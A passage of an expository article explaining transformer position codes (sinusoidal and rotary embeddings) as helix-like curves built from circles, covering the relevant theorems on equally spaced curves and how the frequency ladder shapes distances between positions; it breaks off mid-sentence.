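# Sinusoidal and rotary position embeddings as helices built from circles

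## Why transformers need a position code, and how circles can supply one

A position code is a vector or rotation that gives a transformer a token's position in the text. Transformers are the neural networks inside today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced them for machine translation. Two of the best-known codes are the sinusoidal embedding used in that first transformer and the rotary position embedding (RoPE) used in most current ones. Both use points moving around circles at fixed speeds, which an engineer sets before training.

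A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The first transformer used 512 numbers per token. The word *dog* starts with the same embedding wherever it appears in a sentence. After many layers of arithmetic on these vectors, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

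Researchers often evaluate those probabilities with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* treats it as a kind of branching factor, the effective number of choices the model faces at each step. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability has a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary.

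The context length is the number of tokens a model can process at once. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 draft) gives a common range of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, with special long-context mechanisms reaching 128,000 or even millions. Long contexts require much more computation because attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons.

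### What attention computes

Attention is the one part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for *it* has to pick up something from *chicken*; change *tired* to *wide* and it has to pick up something from *road*. The mechanism multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j (multiply the matching entries, add up the results), which is large when two long vectors point the same way. This is the attention score:

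score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k

d_k is the number of coordinates in a query or key (64 in the first transformer), and dividing by its square root only keeps the scores to a manageable size. The softmax function then turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the updated vector is the weighted sum of the values. The numbers i and j are only labels in the formula, so the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

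The phrases *house boat* and *boat house* mean different things, but self-attention without a position code computes the same two word vectors for both. Suppose *house* has the vector (1, 0) and *boat* has the vector (1, 1). To keep the sums short, each word's query, key and value all equal its vector, and we skip the division by √d_k. The query of *boat* scores 1 against *house* and 2 against itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the new vector for *boat* is 0.27 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (1, 1) = (1, 0.73). *House* scores 1 against both words, so it weights them equally and becomes (1, 0.5). Swapping the words changes none of the dot products, so each word gets the same new vector as before, and only the order of the two vectors changes.

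Without a position code, attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Stacking more layers doesn't help, because the layers between attention steps treat each token separately and identically. Hugging Face's *You could have designed state of the art positional encoding* (2024) tests this by passing the embeddings of "The dog chased another dog" from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, through an attention layer with random weights. The outputs for the two *dog* tokens are identical up to rounding, even though the tokens refer to different animals.

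*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states as a theorem that a transformer with no position signal cannot solve any task whose answer depends on word order. The theorem is too broad as stated, because its proof assumes that every token can attend to every other. Most language models use a causal mask to prevent this, since a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. The mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

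With a mask, the outputs in the example depend on word order. In *house boat*, *house* averages only over itself and stays at (1, 0), while *boat* becomes (1, 0.73) as before. In *boat house*, *boat* stays at (1, 1) and *house* becomes (1, 0.5). *Transformer Dissection* (2019) contains a general proof that masked attention is not permutation equivariant, and a reader of the Hugging Face post pointed out that the two *dog* outputs no longer match with a mask.

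So a masked model can work without a position code, at least sometimes. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) reports that a six-layer model learned three-digit addition almost perfectly both with and without one. The task is short and has a fixed format, so this is weak evidence about long documents, but *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) also cites earlier work that trained masked transformers without a code. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) treats it as an open question whether masked models still need an explicit code.

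The mask provides information about order only indirectly, though. In the first layer, the last token of a text averages over everything before it, and swapping two earlier tokens doesn't change that average. Their order can affect the last token only from the second layer on, once the earlier tokens' vectors depend on what came before them. A position code makes order available from the first layer.

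### Absolute position, relative position and the trouble with counting

A token's absolute position is its place counted from the start of the sequence, such as 137th. Relative position is the distance between two tokens, such as three places back. Much of language and code depends on relative position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives the example of finding the closest definition to the left of some point in a program, where the line number hardly matters.

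Gaps also have a practical advantage over absolute positions when a sequence is longer than any the model trained on, a problem that a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street raises. If training stopped at 5,000 tokens, position 5,001 is new to the model, but a gap of three tokens is familiar wherever it occurs.

The most obvious position code is a counter that adds 1 to every coordinate of the first token's vector, 2 to every coordinate of the second, and so on, but its values soon become much larger than those of the embeddings. Embedding values cluster around zero; in the 50-number sample vector that Jurafsky and Martin print, every entry lies between about −1.2 and 1.4. If we add 3,000 to each entry, the differences between word vectors become tiny compared with the entries themselves. The problem gets worse with every token because a counter has no upper limit.

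Dividing the counter by the length of the text keeps it between 0 and 1, but the same position then gets different codes in texts of different lengths. Token 5 gets 0.5 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.0005 in a text of 10,000. Dividing by a fixed maximum gives each position the same code in every text, but the scale then ends at that maximum, and neighbouring codes differ so little that the network can barely tell them apart.

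Hugging Face next tries writing the position in binary, with one digit per coordinate. Every value is now 0 or 1, and each position keeps the same code in every text. The last digit flips at every token, the one before it at every second token, and the next at every fourth, so fast digits separate neighbours and slow digits separate distant regions. But the code jumps. Going from 7 to 8 flips all four digits, from 0111 to 1000, while going from 0 to 8 flips only one, so distance between codes has little to do with distance in the text. A better code would keep this arrangement of fast and slow coordinates but make them change smoothly.

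### One circle, then several

Put a point on a circle and turn it by a fixed angle for every token. At position p its two coordinates are

(r cos pθ, r sin pθ)

The angle θ, in radians per token, is the circle's frequency. Its wavelength, λ = 2π/θ, is the number of tokens in a full turn, so a frequency of 0.1 gives a wavelength of about 63 tokens. The radius r sets how much weight this frequency carries in the whole code. Neither coordinate can exceed r, however long the text, so the circle avoids the counter's main problem.

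The circle also represents a gap of k tokens as the same turn, kθ, whether the gap starts at position 5 or position 5,000. The dot product of the points at positions m and n is r² cos((m − n)θ), which depends on the gap m − n but not on the absolute positions.

One circle is not enough, because positions a full wavelength apart land on the same point. With a wavelength of 60 tokens, for example, positions 20, 80 and 140 coincide. A wavelength of 100,000 tokens avoids repeats within any ordinary document, but it places neighbouring positions so close together that they are hard to tell apart.

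Clocks avoid this problem by using hands that turn at different speeds. Measured in minutes, the minute hand has a wavelength of 60 and the hour hand a wavelength of 720. The minute hand points in the same direction at 3:20 and 4:20, but the hour hand moves 30 degrees between those times. Between 3:20 and 3:21, the hour hand moves only half a degree, which is hard to see, but the minute hand moves six. The positions of the two hands repeat every twelve hours, and adding a slower third hand would lengthen that period.

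Li uses the same picture of several clocks for the sinusoidal code, in a small example with eight coordinates and therefore four circles. The table shows where each clock's hand points at a few positions, in degrees from its starting direction.

| Frequency | Wavelength (tokens) | Position 1 | Position 44 | Position 628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 57.3° | 1.0° | 342° |
| 0.1 | 63 | 5.7° | 252° | 358° |
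| 0.01 | 628 | 0.6° | 25° | 359.8° |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.06° | 2.5° | 36° |

Positions 44 and 0 almost coincide on the fastest circle but are far apart on the next one. Position 628 is harder to tell from position 0 because the two are within two degrees of each other on both middle circles and within about 18 degrees on the fastest, so most of the difference comes from the slowest circle. Position 1 differs from position 0 mainly on the fastest circle.

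With several circles, the dot product of two codes is the sum of r_i² cos((m − n)θ_i) over all of them, which still depends only on the gap. But attention doesn't automatically get relative position from this, at least when the model adds the code to its input, because the model mixes the codes with the word vectors and then applies learned query and key matrices before computing the score. Li notes that the model still has to learn to use the structure. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, added position vectors make it easy to pick up nearness and patterns tied to absolute places, but hard to pick up relative patterns beyond nearness.

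Vaswani and colleagues chose sines partly because they hoped their model would handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. A sine has a value at every position, so one can compute a code for position 50,000 even if no training sequence was that long, but one has to test whether the rest of the network uses that code sensibly.

### Where the helix comes in

Add a steady drift to a single circle, at right angles to it, and the point climbs as it turns:

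(r cos pθ, r sin pθ, cp)

This is a helix, the shape of a coil spring, where c is the climb per token. It is useful because the straight-line distance between two of its points depends only on how many tokens apart they are. For a gap of k tokens, the squared distance is 4r² sin²(kθ/2) + c²k².

The drift has the same faults as a plain counter, so transformer position codes leave it out and use more circles instead. Over a short stretch this makes little difference, because an arc of a slow circle is nearly straight. A circle with a frequency of 1/10,000 radians per token turns by about half a degree in 100 tokens. A fast circle combined with a slow one therefore looks locally like a spring, although the full curve needs four dimensions and eventually bends round and closes up on itself. Here, "helix" or "screw line" means any curve with this equal-distance property, in any number of dimensions.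 A theorem gives the form of all such curves, which are built mainly from circles.

Transformers use the circles in two ways. The sinusoidal design of Vaswani and colleagues takes the circles' coordinates, which are sines and cosines at a fixed range of frequencies, and adds them to each token's vector before the first layer. RoPE, developed by Jianlin Su, rotates each pair of coordinates in the query and key vectors by position times frequency, without adding anything to the input. Position then affects the score through the gap between the two tokens. The research group EleutherAI describes RoPE as unifying the absolute and relative approaches.

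## Choosing the curve: why equal spacing everywhere leads to circles

An engineer designing a position code can begin by requiring the helix's equal-distance property. If f(p) is the vector for position p, this means

|f(p) − f(q)| = F(|p − q|)

for some function F and every pair of positions. Circles and helices meet the requirement. Nothing essentially different does, as long as the curve is continuous and fits into finitely many dimensions.

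Most smooth curves don't space positions equally everywhere. If the cosine is twice as large as the sine, for example, (2 cos pθ, sin pθ) traces an ellipse. At a low frequency, the step from one token to the next is about twice as long at the ends of the short axis as at the ends of the long one. Using only sines also gives unequal steps, because sin pθ changes slowly near its peaks and troughs and quickly in between. To keep the steps equal, each sine needs a cosine of the same frequency and size.

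Attention uses dot products rather than distances. Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, show that if the dot product depends only on the gap, then so does the distance, but the converse fails. For example, the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line are evenly spaced, but the dot products of neighbouring points differ, since 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 6. The distance requirement therefore allows more curves.

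### The theorem

Von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941), in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*, classified all the continuous curves that meet the distance requirement. These are the screw lines, and F is the screw function of the curve. In finitely many dimensions every screw line has the form

f(p) = (r_1 cos pθ_1, r_1 sin pθ_1, …, r_m cos pθ_m, r_m sin pθ_m, cp)

in a suitable coordinate system. It consists of m circles, each with its own radius and frequency, and at most one straight line, along which the point drifts by c per token.

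The circles may be visible only in a suitable coordinate system. Rotating the whole curve preserves its distances but mixes its coordinates, so each coordinate may become a sum of waves at every frequency. There may then be no two coordinates that trace a circle, even though the curve is still built from circles.

A curve that fills n dimensions combines n/2 circles if n is even, or (n − 1)/2 circles and a straight line if n is odd. The only choice is a circle in a plane, an ordinary helix in three dimensions, and a pair of circles in four. A code that fills the 512 dimensions of the first transformer's embeddings must combine 256 circles.

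The squared distance across a gap of k tokens is

F(k)² = 4r_1² sin²(kθ_1/2) + … + 4r_m² sin²(kθ_m/2) + c²k²

Two points on a circle of radius r, separated by an angle α, are 2r sin(α/2) apart. The circles lie in perpendicular planes, so by Pythagoras the squared distances on the circles sum to the squared distance between two points on the curve. The ordinary helix is the case with one circle.

Choosing the function F, which describes how distance grows with the gap, also determines the curve. Kreyssig (2018) proves in *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture* that two screw lines with the same screw function are the same curve, up to a rigid motion.

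With equal spacing, if any two positions share a vector, the distance for that gap is zero, so all positions that far apart share a vector and the code repeats forever. *A Panorama of Positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition for a bounded curve to repeat every τ tokens: all its frequencies are whole multiples of 2π/τ.

### Tingley's proof

*Metric Transformations of the Real Line* (Tingley, 1985) gives a short proof for finitely many dimensions, based on what happens to the curve when every position shifts by the same amount.

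Shifting every position by s moves f(p) to f(p + s). The gaps between positions stay the same, so the distances between their points do too, and the curve slides along itself without stretching. If the curve doesn't lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, exactly one rigid motion of the whole space, T_s, moves it this way. Shifting by 3 and then by 5 is the same as shifting by 8, and in general T_s followed by T_r is T_(s+r). These motions therefore form a one-parameter group, and the curve is the path of its starting point under them, with f(s) = T_s(f(0)).

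Every rigid motion is an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects the space about the origin, followed by a slide:

T_s(x) = U_s x + b_s

The matrices follow the same addition rule as the motions, so they commute. Commuting orthogonal matrices split the space into perpendicular planes and lines, the same ones for every s. U_s rotates each plane by some angle. On each line, it can only multiply by 1 or −1, because it is orthogonal. But a shift by s is a shift by s/2 done twice, so the multiplier is the square of 1 or −1, which is 1. The matrices therefore rotate some planes and leave every remaining direction unchanged.

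In each plane that the matrices rotate, we can remove the slide by moving the origin. Rotating and then sliding in a plane is the same as rotating about a different centre, and because the motions commute, that centre is the same for every s. We move the origin there. In the directions that the matrices leave unchanged, the motions can only slide.

The last step uses continuity. The angle for a shift of s + r is the angle for s plus the angle for r, up to full turns, and the slides add in the same way. A continuous function with this property is proportional to s. Each circle therefore turns at a constant rate, and the slide goes in one fixed direction at a constant speed, so there is at most one line. Without continuity there are stranger solutions, and Tingley cites an additive function that takes every real value on every interval.

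Tingley also proved that if a curve meets the requirement for positions between −a and a, exactly one curve in the same space extends it to all positions and still meets the requirement. A small shift keeps most of the interval inside itself, which is enough to determine the corresponding small motion, and repeating small motions gives the large ones. So an equally spaced code over a finite context window determines the code for every later position.

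A network trained on the window may still be unable to use those later positions, because the slowest circles barely curve within that window. Over 512 tokens, a circle with a frequency of 1/10,000 departs from a straight line by about 0.03% of its radius.

### Removing the straight line

Only the term c²k² grows without limit. If the engineer also wants the position vectors to stay below some fixed length however long the text is, c must be zero, which leaves only circles.

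If the curve is bounded and every circle is centred at the origin, all position vectors have the same length, √(r_1² + … + r_m²), so their dot products, like the distances between them, depend only on the gap between positions. The original transformer has 256 circles of radius 1, so its position vectors have length 16.

Dropping the line is an engineering choice that the theorem doesn't require, and researchers have found a straight-line term in how language models represent numbers.

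### Infinitely many circles

A Hilbert space can have infinitely many coordinates and still have lengths and dot products. In such a space a screw line can have a continuous spread of frequencies instead of a finite list. Von Neumann and Schoenberg's general formula, as Belton and colleagues state it, is

F(k)² = ∫ sin²(ku)/u² dμ(u), with u running from 0 to infinity

Here u is half a frequency, and μ, the spectral measure, assigns non-negative weights to the frequencies. A circle of radius r and frequency θ contributes a weight of r²θ² at u = θ/2. This is the square of its speed, since a point on the circle travels rθ per token. A straight line contributes its squared speed, c², at u = 0. The curve fits into finitely many dimensions exactly when μ has weight at only finitely many frequencies. The only condition on μ besides non-negativity is that the integral of 1/u² with respect to μ, from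 1 to infinity, is finite. This keeps the total squared radius of the fast circles finite.

Von Neumann's proof of the general case also works with the group of shifts, but it uses Stone's theorem, which describes one-parameter groups in Hilbert space. Tingley's proof needs only planes and rotations.

A standard example is F(k)² = |k|, where the distance between two points is the square root of the gap between their positions. *Crinkled Arcs and Brownian Motion* (Wood, 2025) constructs this curve from functions. The point for position p, between 0 and 1, is the function that equals 1 up to p and 0 after it. The functions for p and q differ only between p and q, so their squared distance, the integral of their squared difference, is |p − q|. Steps over non-overlapping intervals are perpendicular because the functions change in different places, so the curve seems to turn a right angle at every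 point.

The same geometry describes Brownian motion, the random jitter of pollen grains in water. Independent movements correspond to perpendicular steps, and the variance of a movement corresponds to a squared distance.

*Krein's Spectral Theory and the Paley–Wiener Expansion for Fractional Brownian Motion* (Dzhaparidze and van Zanten, 2005) gives the spectral measure. For ordinary Brownian motion this measure is flat, meaning that frequency bands of equal width carry equal weight. A circle with radius r and frequency θ has weight r²θ², so r² has to fall as 1/θ².

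They also give an older series, due to Paley and Wiener, that produces the same distances over a limited stretch from a line and an infinite list of circles. Stretched to a window of L tokens, the circles have wavelengths L, L/2, L/3 and so on, and the squared distance is

F(k)² = k²/L + (2L/π²) [sin²(πk/L) + sin²(2πk/L)/4 + sin²(3πk/L)/9 + …]

For gaps up to L, this adds up to exactly k. At a gap of 2L, all the sines are zero and the line alone gives 4L, whereas the flat measure gives 2L. So two different screw lines can agree throughout the window and differ beyond it. Suzuki (2026), in *Analytic Theories Around the Simplest Screw*, states the general fact that an interval need not determine the spectral measure. Tingley's result about intervals requires finitely many dimensions.

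Suppose we cut the series short for a window of 1,000 tokens, keeping only the line and the first 255 circles, which together fill 511 dimensions. The squared distance at a gap of 500 is still close to the intended value, at 499.6 instead of 500, but at a gap of 1 it is 0.48, less than half the intended value of 1.

More circles would improve the match at a gap of 1, but no finite number reproduces the square root at arbitrarily small gaps. A point on finitely many circles has a finite speed, so over very short gaps its distance grows in proportion to the gap rather than to its square root. The match also fails at very large gaps, where circles alone keep the distance bounded and adding a line makes it grow in proportion to the gap.

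Dot products have a similar limitation. Kar and Karnick use von Neumann and Schoenberg's theorem to prove Bochner's theorem, which states that dot products that depend only on the gap are mixtures of cosines with non-negative weights. With a continuous spread of frequencies, the mixture can be a bell curve or e^(−|k|), both of which fade as the gap k grows and never recover. A finite sum of cosines can't do this, because at some larger gap it always returns arbitrarily close to its starting value. An engineer with finitely many circles can only push that return beyond the length of the longest text.

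### Whole-number positions

The theorem allows any real number as a position, but token positions are whole numbers. Every shift is then a repetition of the shift by one token, which changes two details.

Turning by θ and turning by θ + 2π are the same motion, so frequencies matter only up to 2π. Frequencies above π add no new distances, because a circle with frequency 2π − θ is a mirror image of one with frequency θ. The fastest circle in the original transformer has frequency 1, well below both limits.

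The other change is that there are no half-token shifts. Tingley needed them to rule out a multiplier of −1. Without them, a single coordinate can alternate between r and −r, so two positions differ in that coordinate by 2r if the gap between them is odd and by 0 if it is even. The distance still depends only on the gap, as required, and this uses one coordinate instead of the two a circle needs.

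*Representing Unordered Data Using Complex-Weighted Multiset Automata* (2020) treats the sinusoidal code as the state of a simple machine that multiplies its state by the same diagonal matrix for every token. The matrix has complex entries, and an equivalent machine with real numbers exists only if they come in conjugate pairs, e^(iθ) and e^(−iθ). Each pair amounts to one circle. The number −1 is its own conjugate, so it needs no partner.

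If a code fills n dimensions, the vectors for n + 2 consecutive tokens determine all the others, because shifting the first n + 1 vectors along by one token determines the motion that takes each vector to the next.

Whole-number positions also make the square-root curve easier to reproduce, since no gap is shorter than one token. If position p gets a vector of p ones followed by zeros, the squared distance between two positions is exactly the gap between them. With two coordinates, positions 0, 1 and 2 become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), three corners of a square, which lie on one circle with a frequency of π/2. With four coordinates, two circles with frequencies of π/4 and 3π/4 give the right distance for every gap up to four. This method needs one coordinate per token, which is far too many for a long text.

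### Starting from the shift instead of the distance

In *Encoding Word Order in Complex Embeddings*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) arrived at circles without requiring equal distances. They wanted word vectors that change with position, and they made each coordinate a complex number, which holds two real coordinates. Multiplying by a complex number rotates and scales that pair.

They set two conditions. Moving a word along by n tokens should multiply its coordinate by a number w(n) that depends on n but not on where the word started, and the coordinate should stay bounded however long the text is. Moving by n and then by m is the same as moving by n + m, so w(n + m) = w(n)w(m), and therefore w(n) = w(1)^n. Writing z_1 for w(1) and z_2 for the value at position 0 gives

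g(p) = z_2 z_1^p, with |z_1| ≤ 1

If |z_1| is 1, the point goes round a circle. If it is smaller, the point spirals inwards, and with |z_1| = 0.99 less than 1% of the radius is left after 500 tokens. The spiral stays bounded because positions only run forwards from zero, but equal spacing excludes it, since a step late in the text would be shorter than an early one. Wang and colleagues fixed |z_1| at 1 to avoid enforcing the limit |z_1| ≤ 1 during training.

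Their conditions also apply to one complex coordinate at a time, so they assume the split into separate planes that Tingley derives.

In their model, every coordinate of every word has its own learned radius, frequency and starting angle. A coordinate with a frequency near zero hardly changes with position, so it works like an ordinary word embedding. They report better results in text classification, translation and language modelling than with ordinary embeddings or earlier position codes. But their model also adds complex-valued networks and learned frequencies, so these results are weak evidence that the two conditions are the right ones.

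The theorem fixes the form of the curve, but neither derivation determines its frequencies or radii. If all 256 frequencies were multiples of 2π/10, for example, the code would repeat every ten tokens and still meet the distance requirement. The frequencies and radii must be chosen on other grounds, and Vaswani and colleagues chose equal radii and frequencies in a geometric progression.

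## Choosing the frequencies: the geometric ladder of the original transformer

Vaswani and colleagues filled the coordinates of each position vector in pairs. At position p, pair i is

(sin pθ_i, cos pθ_i), with θ_i = 10,000^(−2i/d)

The number of coordinates is d, which is 512 in the original transformer's base model, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. Each pair is a point on a circle of radius 1. Because the sine comes first, the point starts at (0, 1) and moves clockwise, but this doesn't affect distances. Each frequency is a fixed fraction of the one before it, about 0.965 when d is 512, so the frequencies form a geometric ladder.

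The fastest circle has a frequency of 1 and needs about 6.3 tokens for a full turn. "Attention Is All You Need" describes the wavelengths as running from 2π to 10,000 · 2π (about 63,000) tokens. The slowest circle needs slightly fewer, about 60,600, because i stops at 255, one step before the value that would give 10,000 · 2π.

Vaswani and colleagues gave two reasons for their choice. The first was the hope that the model would cope with longer sequences. The second was that a gap of k tokens turns each circle by a fixed angle wherever the gap starts, so a single matrix of rotations converts every position vector into the one k tokens later. They hypothesised that this would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position. Both reasons apply to circles with any frequencies, so neither explains why the frequencies should form a geometric ladder or why it should run down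 to 1/10,000.

All the position vectors have the same length, 16, which *Beyond Sinusoids* (2026), a paper proposing wavelets as a replacement, describes as uniform amplitude across all positions. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), an overview, reports an argument that the variance across a vector's coordinates is small at early positions and large at late ones. These statements can both be true because vectors of the same length can have different means, and therefore different variances. Position 0 is (0, 1, 0, 1, …), whose coordinates have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. Far into a very long text, the points are scattered around their circles, so the mean is close to zero and the variance is close to 1/2. The squares of the coordinates sum to 256 in both cases.

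A position vector is equivalent to a list of 256 angles, one per circle. The set of all such lists is a torus. With two circles, the torus is a square whose opposite edges are joined, like the surface of a doughnut. As the position increases, the code crosses this square in a straight line, re-entering at the opposite edge each time it leaves. With 256 circles, the torus has 256 dimensions, and the code follows a single curve that winds around it.

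### A code with eight coordinates

With d = 8, the ladder has the same four frequencies as Li's clocks: 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The original 512-coordinate code contains these four circles, numbered 0, 64, 128 and 192.

If two positions are k tokens apart, a circle with frequency θ contributes 4 sin²(kθ/2) to the squared distance between their position vectors. The contribution is 0 when those k steps bring the point on the circle back to where it started, and 4 when they take it to the opposite side.

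| Gap (tokens) | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.001 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 3.68 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 3.68 | 0.92 | 5.75 |

The numbers shift one column to the right from each row to the next, because a circle with a frequency of 0.1 turns as far in 100 tokens as a circle with a frequency of 1 does in 10. Multiplying the gap by ten adds one new number on the left and drops a tiny one on the right. The new number lies between 0 and 4 and averages 2, so the squared distance grows slowly, by an average of 2 for each tenfold increase in the gap. The first tenfold increase adds 3.68 and the second only 0.28, because the fastest circle is nearly opposite its starting point after 10 tokens and fairly close to it after 100.

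With so few circles, these ripples are large enough to make a farther token look closer than a nearer one. At a gap of 6 tokens, the fastest circle has almost completed a turn, and the squared distance is 0.43, less than half the value for neighbouring tokens. The full code avoids this problem because many other circles turn at intermediate speeds, and its squared distance rises from about 14 at a gap of 1 to about 135 at a gap of 6.

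### Why distance grows like a logarithm

The full code adds up 256 such contributions, and an integral gives a good approximation to the sum. The frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with neighbours (2/d) ln b apart, where b is the base, 10,000. A narrow band of frequencies of width dθ therefore contains about (d / (2 ln b)) · dθ/θ circles. Each contributes 2(1 − cos kθ), which is another way of writing 4 sin²(kθ/2), so

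F(k)² ≈ (d / ln b) ∫ (1 − cos kθ) dθ/θ, with θ running from 1/b to 1

Circles with frequencies far below 1/k have barely moved after k tokens and contribute almost nothing. Those with frequencies far above 1/k have turned to many different angles, so their cosines roughly cancel and each contributes about 2. The number of circles with frequencies between 1/k and 1 is proportional to ln k, and the circles in between the two groups add a constant. For gaps well above 1 and well below b, the result is

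F(k)² ≈ (d / ln b)(ln k + 0.577)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. With d = 512 and b = 10,000, this is about 32 + 128 log₁₀ k. It gives 160 at a gap of 10, where the exact sum is 164, and 288 at a gap of 100, which matches the exact sum. It fails at a gap of 1, where it gives 32 instead of 14. For gaps well beyond 10,000 the squared distance levels off near 512, because by then even the slowest circles have turned to scattered angles.

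*Transformer Upgrade Roadmap* (Su, 2024) and *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) derive the corresponding integral for the sum or average of the cosines, up to a constant factor. Neither gives the formula for distances, which follows from that integral by a short calculation.

Doubling the gap adds about 39 to the squared distance, whether the gap goes from 10 tokens to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. This is useful if a difference of 10 tokens matters a lot between nearby words and very little between distant paragraphs, which is an assumption about language.

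### Positions that nearly coincide

Positions 0 and 44 almost coincide on the fastest circle because 44 is almost exactly seven times 2π. Position 710 is even closer to position 0, less than a hundredth of a degree away. Both near matches come from familiar approximations to π, 22/7 and 355/113, which give 44/7 and 710/113 for 2π.

The other circles keep these positions apart. In the eight-coordinate code, the circle with frequency 0.1 is 108 degrees from its starting direction after 710 tokens, and the squared distance between the codes for positions 0 and 710 is 3.7. In the full code, even the second-fastest circle alone separates positions 0 and 44. It turns only 3.5% more slowly than the fastest, but after 44 tokens it is 88 degrees short of completing its seventh turn.

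No two whole-number positions have exactly the same vector, because the fastest circle repeats only at multiples of 2π tokens, and no whole number of tokens is a multiple of 2π. But vectors can nearly repeat. In the eight-coordinate code, this happens after 6,283 tokens, when the slowest circle completes a turn. Each circle turns exactly ten times as fast as the next slower one, so they all complete a whole number of turns together, and position 6,283 ends up closer to position 0 than position 1 is.

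*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) treats a full turn of the slowest circle as a general limit on the context length, because it takes the code to repeat after that turn. This is nearly right for the eight-coordinate code but wrong for the full ladder, where most of the other circles are not back at their starting points when the slowest one is. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that if the frequencies have no common period, the sum of cosines has a single highest point. Attention can then in principle pick out the token at any fixed gap, however long the text, and numerical checks confirmed this up to gaps of about 50,000 tokens. However, the weights trained on short sequences didn't have this property, and they did worse as the sequences grew longer.

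### Other ways to space the frequencies

A code whose circles all have the same frequency is no better than a single circle.

Equally spaced frequencies make neighbours easy to tell apart, but beyond about ten tokens every gap looks much the same. If the 256 frequencies are 1/256, 2/256 and so on up to 1, the squared distance between two positions is 82 at a gap of 1, 542 at 10, 515 at 100 and 513 at 1,000. This is because 90% of the frequencies lie between 0.1 and 1, where the geometric ladder has only a quarter of its circles. *Improving Transformers using Faithful Positional Encoding* (2024) describes the same difference when it says that the original code has a strong low-pass property, meaning that it favours slow waves.

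The equally spaced code also nearly repeats after 1,608 tokens, when its slowest circle completes a turn, because all the other frequencies are whole-number multiples of the slowest. Delaying the repeat to 63,000 tokens while keeping the fastest frequency at 1 would take 10,000 circles, or 20,000 coordinates.

In the blog post *Insights on Rotation Based Position Embedding*, Zhao (2026) rejects equal spacing for a related reason. If a query and a key are identical, their score should stay above the average score of unrelated tokens at any distance, but with equally spaced frequencies the sum of cosines repeatedly drops below zero. However, *MAST* (2025), which studies a transformer that coordinates several agents moving through space, tries both spacings on the hypothesis that the best one depends on the task.

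Random frequencies are known as Fourier features. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that predict the colour at a coordinate, such as the location of a pixel. Given the raw coordinates, these networks produce blurry images, because they learn gradual changes much faster than fine detail.

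They explain this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes a network's output for another. Replacing the raw coordinates with points on circles makes the kernel depend only on the difference between the two inputs, and the frequencies control how quickly it falls off as the inputs move apart. The network learns fine detail too slowly if the frequencies are too low, and if they are too high, it fits the training points but gets the values between them wrong.

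In a one-dimensional test, the case closest to text, Tancik and colleagues drew 16 frequencies from four kinds of distribution. One was uniform on a logarithmic scale, which is the random counterpart of the geometric ladder. The standard deviation of the frequencies predicted the test error, and the shape of the distribution made hardly any difference. In all seven comparisons on images, medical scans and three-dimensional scenes, frequencies drawn from a bell curve gave better results than a geometric ladder. On images of text, for example, they scored 30.5 decibels for reconstruction, against 27.6 for the ladder. However, the ladder was at a disadvantage because its waves ran only along the coordinate axes, while the random ones ran in all directions. This disadvantage does not arise in one dimension, where all waves run along the same line.

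These results count against geometric spacing as a general rule, but they come from a different problem. Each network fitted one fixed signal, using a spread of frequencies tuned to that kind of signal. A position code has to handle gaps from one token to thousands at once, and a bell curve of frequencies has only one scale. With a standard deviation of 1, for example, the average cosine falls to about 1% by a gap of three tokens, and its values at longer gaps differ only by random fluctuations.

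Several other smooth spacings do about as well as the geometric one, at least in theory. Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Road*, wanted the dot product of two position vectors to shrink as the gap between the positions grows, since distant words are usually less related. He found that almost any smooth and steadily changing set of frequencies works if there are enough circles. When he plotted several, only equal spacing stood out, because its curve crosses zero. Some of the others fell faster at short range and some at long range, and he thought none was clearly best.

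He also suggested starting with the ladder and letting training adjust the frequencies. Tancik and colleagues tried this on images and saw no improvement, because the frequencies barely changed.

### The ladder as digits of a number

*Transformer Path to Upgrade* (Su, 2023) compares the circles to the digits of a number in any base, not just binary. Splitting 759 into the decimal digits 7, 5 and 9 keeps each input small, as binary digits do, and neighbouring numbers still differ by at least 1 in some digit.

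To find a digit of p in base β, divide p by a power of β, round down and take the remainder after division by β:

digit i = ⌊p / β^i⌋ mod β

Digit 0 is the last one. The angle of circle i is

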